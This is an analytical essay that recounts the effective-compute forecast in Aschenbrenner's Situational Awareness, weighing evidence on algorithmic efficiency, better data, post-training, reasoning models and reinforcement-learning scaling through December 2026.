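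*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a design can change the slope. The researchers tuned each design separately and let some models grow deeper during training. A model that grew needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10²¹. The second figure comes from a run with eight times the compute of the largest one used for the fit, and its loss matched the prediction. Chen and colleagues project a 2.7-fold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP. So gains since the transformer can also depend on scale, but this one rises by only about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubled.

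### Better data as the rival explanation

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of what outsiders call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Developers were also spending heavily on such data, and two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge offers the argument as an impression from working in the field, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more.

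In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the GPT-2 recipe to a 2025 one improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

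Those factors multiply to 44, but the measured improvement from changing both was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, though, the combined gain is well below the product of the separate gains, much as it was for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

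The experiment supports Millidge only for small models, and the value of better data can also depend on scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of it. Filtered text produced better models when compute was scarce. At 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample produced better models after enough passes through the text, since large models could learn something even from poor pages. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text could become the best choice from about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is nearly 50,000 times GPT-4's training compute, so developers still have good reason to filter in 2027.

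The data explanation and the scale explanation partly apply to different measurements. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured loss on general text, as did Gundlach and colleagues, and exam-style training data does little to improve that loss. Better data therefore probably doesn't explain most of the 22,000-fold gain. It is much more likely to explain the faster progress that researchers find in benchmark scores. Even there the explanation is incomplete, as Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs and still found very fast progress.

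### Sorting what people call algorithmic progress

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides the subject into five parts:

- changes to the core learning method, which he credits with probably less than a tenfold gain since 2018 (about 30% a year), apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing
- methods that let a model take in much longer texts, which he considers very important but can't quantify
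- tuning for particular hardware, which has a ceiling because no chip can exceed 100% of its peak speed
- better data, including text from paid experts and from larger models
- changes that efficiency describes poorly, such as training models to reason at length or to handle images

Gains from hardware tuning are easy to count twice. Suppose a lab buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. An estimate of training compute based on actual utilisation already includes that recovery, so counting it as algorithmic progress too would count it twice. Byrnes suspects that gains of this sort are included in the fourfold algorithmic progress a year that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave as a guess. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed published utilisation figures for large runs from 2019 to 2025, which varied by less than a factor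 of two.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small model, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning methods, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from data. He chose these factors to fit his account, so they show only that it is possible. He says he has never trained a language model. One commenter listed 15 methods from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, many of which came after 2023, the last year their study covers.

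### If compute growth slows

Excluding post-training gains, effective compute in Aschenbrenner's trend grows by one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, half from training compute and half from efficiency. If training compute stopped growing and efficiency gains were independent of scale, effective compute would still grow by half an OOM a year. If efficiency gains depend on scale, they would slow too, and effective compute would grow by less than that.

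Forethought estimated how much efficiency gains depend on scale, using the larger totals from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for a lab that kept up with the compute frontier, but only 155-fold for one that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months for the first lab and every 13 months for the second. Most of the second lab's gain came from replacing the LSTM, a one-time change.

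| Evidence | What it covers | Efficiency gain at fixed compute, in OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss, assuming the same gain at every scale | 0.43 |
| Forethought | Loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2017–2025, including the switch to transformers | 0.27 |
| Patel and Han | Easy tests at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025, with better data | 0.20 |
| Byrnes | Core learning methods since 2018 | about 0.11 |
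| Gundlach and colleagues | Scale-independent innovations only, 2012–2023 | 0.04 |

The measured growth in efficiency depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency gain grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but stays at a factor of two compared with ordinary transformers. Aschenbrenner projects forward from GPT-4, which was already a transformer, so any growth in the transformer's lead over the LSTM adds nothing to his forecast.

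This doesn't make the rate estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues purely an artefact. As another commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out, their data include many models from after 2018, with different dates and amounts of compute. If later models had been no better than earlier ones of the same size, the fit should in principle have shown no progress, although it separates the effects of date and compute poorly.

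If better data explains the efficiency gains, progress can continue without bigger training runs as long as developers can keep improving their data. Patel and Han mostly compared different selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed archive. Text from paid experts and synthetic text might extend the trend, but Patel and Han tested neither. Millidge became slightly more pessimistic about artificial general intelligence arriving early because models seemed to need so much hand-made material for each new skill.

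Progress since GPT-4 provides a rough test of whether efficiency gains depend on scale. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, yet they improved a great deal. Given the scaling exponents for LSTMs and transformers, tripling compute raises the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by a factor of only about 1.4, and that isn't a gain over GPT-4, which was already a transformer. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho considers better data a more plausible explanation than scale dependence for recent progress without much growth in compute. If he is right, a slowdown in training compute would weaken Aschenbrenner's forecast less than the history of the transformer suggests, and a shortage of useful new data would weaken it more.

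## Post-training, thinking time and the limits of text data

The third driver in Aschenbrenner's projection is "unhobbling", his word for the gains made after pretraining. In Situational Awareness he judged these gains to be roughly as large as those from compute and efficiency, but he did not estimate their total.

### The evidence in 2024

He relied mainly on four results, and they measured quite different things.

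In human-feedback training, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 on sample answers from people and then applying this method. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI had pretrained both on the same number of tokens, so pretraining the larger model had taken about 130 times as much compute. But the training aimed to produce answers that raters prefer, and Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that InstructGPT did little or no better than GPT-3 on many standard language tests.

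The figure of over 10 times for step-by-step reasoning applies to mathematics and reasoning problems. Researchers put a few worked solutions in the prompt, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. On two sets of arithmetic problems, this improved a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters would have. Davidson and colleagues put that gain at about 9 times, but found smaller gains on other mathematics tests and with newer models. The largest PaLM was also a weak baseline because it had been trained on too little text for its size. The longer answers cost up to ten times as much to produce.

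Aschenbrenner's third figure, 5 to 30 times, comes from Epoch AI's summary of the same survey by Davidson and colleagues, so it is not independent of the figure for step-by-step reasoning. The survey also covers tools, agent software, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. In one case, GPT-3.5 with agent software beat GPT-4 with a plain prompt on short programming problems, using about 80 times the usual compute per answer. Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for published cases in which a small model with some technique beat a larger one without it, and ran no experiments of their own.

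The fourth result is the most relevant to automated research because it involves agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested agents based on GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, system administration and question answering. With only pretraining, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's June 2023 version reached 30% with the same simple agent software, and METR's best software raised that to 38%. Aschenbrenner presented the whole rise as unhobbling, which is fair, but the last step was not statistically significant. Nearly all the measurable gain came from OpenAI's post-training, which helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

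### Why the gains do not add up in OOMs

A compute-equivalent gain can in principle express any of this, but its size depends on the test. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on carefully cleaned scientific text, and took the most common answer from many attempts at each question. Using a simple fitted trend, Davidson and colleagues estimated Minerva's gain at 12 times on a broad science exam and 1.2 million times on MATH, a set of competition problems. They considered some of these numbers implausibly high. A huge gain may mean only that extra pretraining barely helps on that test, which makes almost any other improvement look enormous by comparison.

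Some improvements have no equivalent in pretraining compute. A language model without a browser can't look up today's news, however long its pretraining was. The gains from different techniques also overlap, and Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain is well below the product of the individual gains. If the gains did multiply, five techniques worth tenfold each would together equal Aschenbrenner's projection for compute and efficiency.

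He was therefore right to leave unhobbling out of his total, but that means he did not quantify the step from chatbot to agent, on which the whole forecast depends.

### Trading thinking time for training

Aschenbrenner did try to convert one kind of unhobbling, thinking time, into compute. He treated each token a model writes while reasoning as a word of inner monologue, and assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, which corresponds to a few minutes of human thought. The last column below converts his steps into training compute at the rate he borrowed from a board game.

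| Tokens of reasoning | Human equivalent | Extra thinking time | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None (GPT-4) | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM | 0.8 OOMs |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs | 1.7 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs | 2.5 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs | 3.3 OOMs |

The rate comes from Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 programs that learned by playing against themselves. Before each move, such a program searches through possible continuations, and Jones varied the size of that search from 1 position to 512. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training made up for a search 15 times smaller. A factor of 15 is about 1.2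 OOMs, so

4 OOMs of thinking ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 OOMs of training

Aschenbrenner rounded this to 3 and compared it to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner introduced the calculation with an "if", and the caution was justified. Even for Hex, the evidence doesn't extend to 4 OOMs, since going from 1 position to 512 is an increase of only 2.7 OOMs. Jones's largest training runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, some 200 million times less than GPT-4's. The bigger difference is that a Hex program follows a search procedure that programmers wrote, under fixed rules that determine who has won, whereas a language model has to conduct its own search in words, usually without such rules. In 2024, models tended to go off track or get stuck. Aschenbrenner thought a small amount of extra training might teach them to plan and correct their errors.

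### Running out of text

Aschenbrenner named a shortage of training text as the main risk to his forecast. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl held more than 100 trillion, but removing duplicates left about 30 trillion, and public code on GitHub came to only a few trillion. A lab can train on the same text repeatedly, but he cited research in which the benefit fell to almost nothing after 16 passes.

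At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 times GPT-4's training compute would have 4.2 trillion parameters and need 84 trillion tokens, or nearly three passes through the 30 trillion. Another hundredfold increase in compute would require 28 passes, well beyond the useful limit. So as a rough estimate from his own numbers, the worst of the shortage would come after 2027, although it would come earlier for a lab that wants only good text or deliberately trains a small model for longer. Epoch AI similarly noted in August 2025 that not enough text existed for a pretraining run many OOMs larger than Grok 4.

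Aschenbrenner expected the labs to find a way around the limits of text data. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. It first learned by imitating expert games, then surpassed the experts by playing millions of games against itself. He thought language models had so far done only the imitation.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, in September 2024, three months after the essay. It trained them in a new way, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or code with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, often hundreds, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Over time the model learns to write long chains of reasoning, try another approach when one fails, and check its results, which is close to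 what Aschenbrenner had hoped for.

Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of text, because the model's successful attempts become training data that no person had to write. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a commentary on Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes this as a way of turning compute into data. But the model must already have some chance of success, or there is nothing to reinforce. Labs therefore still need experts to write examples, and the shortage shifts from web pages to good problems and people who can solve them.

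*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to small models at different stages of pretraining. The models solved more problems on the first attempt. But for the larger of these models, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed, and sometimes it fell slightly. This suggests that the training mostly made them more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally.

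Greater reliability can still help an agent a great deal. If a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its tasks, and raising that accuracy to 99.9% lets it finish 90%.

### Faster progress on most measures

The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI compares this with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Over two years the difference adds up to 16 points, equal to the gap between GPT-5, which scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-6 Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5, so the faster pace lasted at least until September 2026.

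*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of ability, then checking how well the curves predicted the results of later models. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete), and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described these measures best, one for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models, which starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

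The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. It tests machine-learning programming, so this result is awkward for a forecast about AI researchers. However, the model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Real researchers don't work under these conditions, and Epoch AI suggests that labs haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at them. The data also included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change with confidence.

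The three measures that did accelerate are weighted heavily toward mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and labs have worked hardest. They are good evidence of faster progress at coding, but much weaker evidence of faster progress at choosing a research question.

### What reasoning was worth in training compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted a curve from training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's older models, then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. OpenAI had probably added less than 20% to the training compute. Reasoning gave essentially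 no benefit on about a tenth of the benchmarks in their wider collection, and very little on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken.

Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, training and thinking time each contributed a roughly threefold gain. The philosopher Toby Ord disagrees in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and attributes most of the gain to longer thinking. Ho and Berg's own data give his view some support, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking. Part of the gain they attribute to training may therefore come from longer thinking.

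Their numbers allow a rough test of the exchange rate from Hex. Extended thinking multiplied Claude 3.7's output by 10 to 20, or 1 to 1.3 OOMs, and was worth about half an OOM of training. At that rate, 4 OOMs of thinking would replace 1.5 to 2 OOMs of training, well below Aschenbrenner's 3. But the uncertainty is large enough that his guess could still be right. If reasoning was worth 100 times the compute, the top of Ho and Berg's range, thinking would account for a factor of 10 of that, and the exchange rate for language models would be about the same as for Hex programs.

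Unlike training, thinking time also adds to the cost of every use. A lab that relies on it for gains may have an excellent automated researcher that is too expensive to run in large numbers.

### How far reinforcement learning can grow

Early reasoning models needed surprisingly little reinforcement learning. The first three estimates below come from Epoch AI. The last assumes that xAI split Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning, as a chart from the model's launch suggested.

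| Model | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Grok 4 | about 2.5 × 10²⁶ | about 100% |

Microsoft and Nvidia first trained their models on reasoning written by other companies' models, so their low figures don't show what training a leading model requires. DeepSeek's run cost about $1 million. If the estimate for Grok 4 is right, xAI used about 400 times as much about six months later.

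Growth like that has to end soon. In spring 2025 Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. At that pace, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as the largest total training runs within about a year, and after that it could grow only as fast as they did. xAI seems to have reached that point by July 2025. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to it.

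Ord's case for a slowdown begins with OpenAI's published curves for a mathematics competition. Giving a model 100 times as much thinking time raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold therefore improves the score about as much as tripling thinking time. This was worthwhile when reinforcement learning made up 1% of training compute, because a tenfold increase added less than a tenth to the total. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

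Ord concluded that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. That figure is too high according to Jones, one of his own sources. Ord assumes that replacing 100 times more training takes 1,000 times more thinking, but Jones's rate is 15 times more thinking for each tenfold increase in training, which gives 15 × 15, or 225. The requirement then falls to about 50,000 times, which is still out of reach for a lab that already uses half its training compute for reinforcement learning. A stronger objection is that Ord's curves show what happens when a lab only adds compute, while in practice labs also keep changing their methods and problems. Ord allowed for one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5, and the ECI kept its pace for the ten months after he wrote, so the slowdown he predicts has not appeared yet.

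More reinforcement learning is not always the best use of a budget. For the smallest model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which the best share rises and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share. Both settings are very far from that of a frontier lab. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5–20%, against 15–35% for pretraining, so each FLOP costs about twice as much.

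Compute alone seems to be a poor guide to the capability of recent models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer says that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. That is under five times GPT-4's estimated compute. If the figure includes reinforcement learning, most of these models used less than half the compute that xAI apparently used for Grok 4's reinforcement learning alone. The largest Claude models may be exceptions.

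The supply of suitable practice may matter more than the supply of chips. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, another commentary on Patel's site, notes that models have improved slowly at operating ordinary websites, although it is easy to check whether an order went through. It attributes this to models' need to repeat a task thousands of times under identical conditions. A lab can copy a software project a thousand times, but it can't send a thousand agents through the same real checkout, and building imitation websites takes a lot of work. Parts of AI research have the same problem, because a lab can't let a model practise on a thousand full-size training runs, even though it can easily measure whether a new training method lowers the loss.

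## Adding the parts: the 2024 projection and a recount for the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner's total includes only training compute and algorithmic efficiency. He described the gains after pretraining separately in words, saying that models had gone from raw text predictors to chatbots and would next become agents able to replace a remote worker. The table gives his figures, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), from Situational Awareness. The last column extends his yearly rates over four years.

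| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | Half an OOM a year from each, for four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 | 2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 | 4 |

### The first jump

The compute figures come from the estimates of each model's training FLOP. For efficiency, Aschenbrenner started with half an OOM a year over four years, or 2 OOMs. But GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so perhaps only two years of better methods separate GPT-2 from GPT-4. That gives 1 OOM, which he considered a conservative lower bound.

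Aschenbrenner also used OpenAI's prices to estimate the gain from better methods. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 and, at launch, $30 for GPT-4's input and $60 for its output. The cost of running a model rises roughly with its parameters, and under the Chinchilla rule parameters grow by half as many OOMs as effective compute. If the price stayed level despite this growth, better methods must have supplied about half of the growth in effective compute. Raw compute grew by 1.5 to 2 OOMs between the two models, so methods would have added about as much again. The calculation is naive, as Aschenbrenner acknowledged, because the price also depends on OpenAI's chips and profit margins.

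His most dramatic efficiency figure is for the cost of running models, so he was right to leave it out of a total for training. He estimates that the cost of getting about half of the MATH competition problems right fell roughly 600-fold in under two years, with a 20-fold drop from Google's Minerva to GPT-4 and a 30-fold drop from GPT-4 to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Epoch AI has found that the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance falls 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

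*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates the same jump with different inputs. It uses Epoch AI's lower estimate for GPT-2, which makes the growth in raw compute about 10,000-fold, and multiplies that by about 80 for four years of efficiency gains at threefold a year. The product is 800,000, or 5.9 OOMs, almost the top of Aschenbrenner's range.

### The second jump

If compute and efficiency each add half an OOM a year, four years bring 4 OOMs, a 10,000-fold increase. Aschenbrenner's best guess was 5, a 100,000-fold increase. He expected about 2 of those to come from efficiency, which leaves 3 for compute. He thought 2 OOMs of compute were very likely by the end of 2027, from a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, but 3 OOMs, from a cluster costing over $100 billion, were only plausible. His total of 5 therefore combines his central guess for efficiency with his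 optimistic case for compute.

A more charitable calculation comes close to 5 OOMs. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 4.8 years before the end of 2027, so one OOM a year would give 4.8. The essay counts four years instead.

The missing OOM matters because Aschenbrenner projected a second jump as large as the first. Four OOMs would fall short of even his lowest figure for the first jump, 4.5. Five would be enough by his numbers, but nearly an OOM short of the 5.9 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. At his pace, that shortfall would mean a delay of about a year, which matters for a forecast that names a date.

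### GPT-4 in a minute

Aschenbrenner wrote that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading lab would be able to train a GPT-4-level model in a minute in 2027. Three months is about 130,000 minutes. Dividing that by 100,000, the 5 OOMs of his best guess, gives 1.3 minutes, so his claim follows from that guess. With 4 OOMs, training would take 13 minutes, and with 3, more than two hours.

Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Wisconsin site to reach over 225 a month by the end of 2027. At 225 a month, one run takes about 3.2 hours. Cutting that to a minute would require methods about 190 times as efficient as GPT-4's. If efficiency tripled every year from March 2023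 to the end of 2027, it would grow 195-fold. If it grew 2.1-fold a year, the run would still take more than five minutes.

Matching an old model is catching up, so the much faster catch-up rates ought to apply here. At MIRI's median rate of 16-fold a year, the run would take about a fiftieth of a second, which is mostly a reason not to extend such a rate over five years.

No lab will literally train such a model in a minute. Training updates the model's parameters many times, and each update depends on the one before. If a run needs 100,000 updates, finishing in a minute would leave 0.6 milliseconds for each. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in a note that training something like 1,440 such models in a day would be more realistic. As a claim about total capacity, the one-minute figure looks about right for the end of 2027.

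### A recount for December 2026

GPT-4 came out 3.75 years ago. An input that grows by a factor of r each year has therefore added

3.75 × log₁₀ r

There are two obvious ways to estimate the growth in raw compute since GPT-4. The largest run with a public estimate, Grok 4's, used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, or 1.4 OOMs more. Epoch AI's trend for frontier language models, fivefold growth a year, gives 2.6 OOMs. The table adds each figure to the efficiency gain at three different rates.

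| | Efficiency at 2.1× a year (1.2 OOMs) | At 3× a year (1.8 OOMs) | At 10× a year (3.75 OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known run (1.4 OOMs) | 2.6 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Fivefold trend (2.6 OOMs) | 3.8 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

Aschenbrenner's projected rate of one OOM a year would have added 3.75 OOMs by now. The totals in the table range from 2.6 to 6.4 OOMs, or from about 400 to more than 2 million times GPT-4's effective compute. Efficiency accounts for 2.5 OOMs of that nearly 4-OOM spread, and raw compute for 1.2.

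**Raw compute.** The trend probably gives too high an estimate. For a model released this month, it implies 8.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice what all of Colossus 2 could deliver in 100 days with 16-bit numbers. Training with 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast, could make up the difference. Grok 4's compute is probably too low an estimate, because the model is 17 months old and labs have built much larger sites since. Budgets and data centers suggest 1 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, which is 1.7 to 2.4 OOMs above GPT-4.

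Compute estimates for individual models are often little better than guesses. Epoch AI lists 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and labels the figure speculative. It reasons that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably used about as much compute as GPT-4, and that Opus 4, which is larger than Sonnet, almost certainly used more.

**Efficiency.** The lowest rate, 2.1 times a year, is the annual average of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for 2012 to 2023. Most of that gain came from the switch to the transformer, which GPT-4 already used, so even this rate may be too high for the years since. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up from the same project, estimates progress of about 1.6 times a year when model size and the amount of data are held fixed. That rate would add only 0.8 OOMs.

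The middle rate is the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which covers pretraining only, as Aschenbrenner's own figure for efficiency does.

The highest rate is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and it covers all of training, including post-training. Suppose pretraining methods improve threefold a year and post-training adds another threefold, which is Anthropic's informal estimate. Multiplied together they make 9 a year, close to Ho's 10. Anyone who uses the 10 and then adds a further allowance for reasoning training has counted it twice. (Ho doubts that Anthropic meant its number to be taken seriously, since the company gave no reasoning for it.)

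Ho, Denain and colleagues provide some direct support for the higher rate. They measured how much ability rose from year to year with training compute held fixed, and the median rise was 0.4 units on their combined scale. Ten times the compute raises ability by 0.39 units on that scale, so the median yearly gain is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute. They had few models to compare, and the yearly rise ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units.

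The extreme totals of 2.6 and 6.4 are less likely than they look, because efficiency is estimated as the progress that compute doesn't explain. If labs have used far more compute than outsiders think, their methods have improved by less. High compute therefore tends to go with low efficiency, which favours the middle totals of 3.8 and 5.1.

A comparison with Aschenbrenner's projection has to use an efficiency rate that excludes post-training. Efficiency gains of threefold a year plus a largest run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP come to 3.8 OOMs, which is almost exactly his pace. Reaching 5 would take another 1.2 OOMs by the end of 2027. He now expects more. In the November letter described in Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*, he projected three years of progress during 2027, which at one OOM a year would bring the total to almost 7.

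### Do equal OOMs bring equal jumps?

A total in OOMs can predict research ability only if each OOM adds a steady amount of it. Aschenbrenner relied on his comparison with children to support this assumption. He noted that AI was developing about three times as fast as a child. A four-year-old preschooler takes 13 years to become a 17-year-old high schooler, and the models made the equivalent progress in four. Another four years at that pace would take the 17-year-old to about 30, when many researchers have a doctorate and some experience.

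Comparing models to schoolchildren is too imprecise to show whether ability grew faster or slower per OOM after GPT-3. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-3 to an elementary schooler, who might be six or eleven. On his figures, GPT-3 was about 2 OOMs above GPT-2, and GPT-4 was 2.5 to 4 OOMs above GPT-3. If GPT-3 was like a six-year-old, ability grew by one year per OOM from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and by about three or four years per OOM from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If it was like an eleven-year-old, growth slowed from 3.5 years per OOM to about two.

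A preschooler also learns from experience, which GPT-2 could not do. The comparison begins with what a model can write and ends with a researcher, whose job is largely to learn from failed experiments. Aschenbrenner answered that the models mostly had the raw intelligence but were held back by obvious handicaps. This may be true, but it makes the comparison hard to test, because any failure can be counted as a handicap.

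*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a speculative essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measures progress in standard deviations instead of school years. A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT (for college entrance), and 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE (for graduate school). GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, so an OOM was worth roughly one standard deviation. In competitive programming and mathematics, the gaps from OpenAI's o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 were also about one standard deviation each, and o3 used ten times the compute of o1.

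At that rate, 5 OOMs would add 5 standard deviations, which is the distance from the median member to the best in a profession of two million people. How well this supports Aschenbrenner depends on where GPT-4 started. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was near the 88th percentile on the law school admission test and below the 5th in competitive programming, a difference of at least 2.8 standard deviations. The comparison is crude because different people take the two tests. But the choice of test moves the starting point by nearly 3 OOMs, and nobody has measured where GPT-4 stood as an AI researcher.

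The essay's method is also less reliable near the top of the human range. Redwood Research suspects that progress there is slower than standard deviations imply, and offers a second rule in which each OOM improves a model's rank 20-fold. Under this rule, a model ranked 8,000th in a field would need 3 OOMs to become the best. Other evidence points to a faster rate. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4.

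Results since GPT-4 give a better test, and they show unequal jumps. GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4 and used about 11 times its training compute. If efficiency tripled each year, the total gain was about 2 OOMs of effective compute. On the combined ability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2 OOMs should have added about 0.77, but the actual gain was 0.49. The Llama 3.1 models gained less from compute than the average family, and their rate would have predicted 0.54, so the shortfall may come from an error in the rate used to convert compute into ability. But buyers and commentators noticed it too, and Transformer reports a widespread view that GPT-4.5 was disappointing.

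Then reasoning models broke the trend in the other direction, raising the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If base effective compute kept growing by one OOM a year, each OOM now comes with more than twice as much improvement. The extra improvement came from the part of the projection that Aschenbrenner left out of his total.

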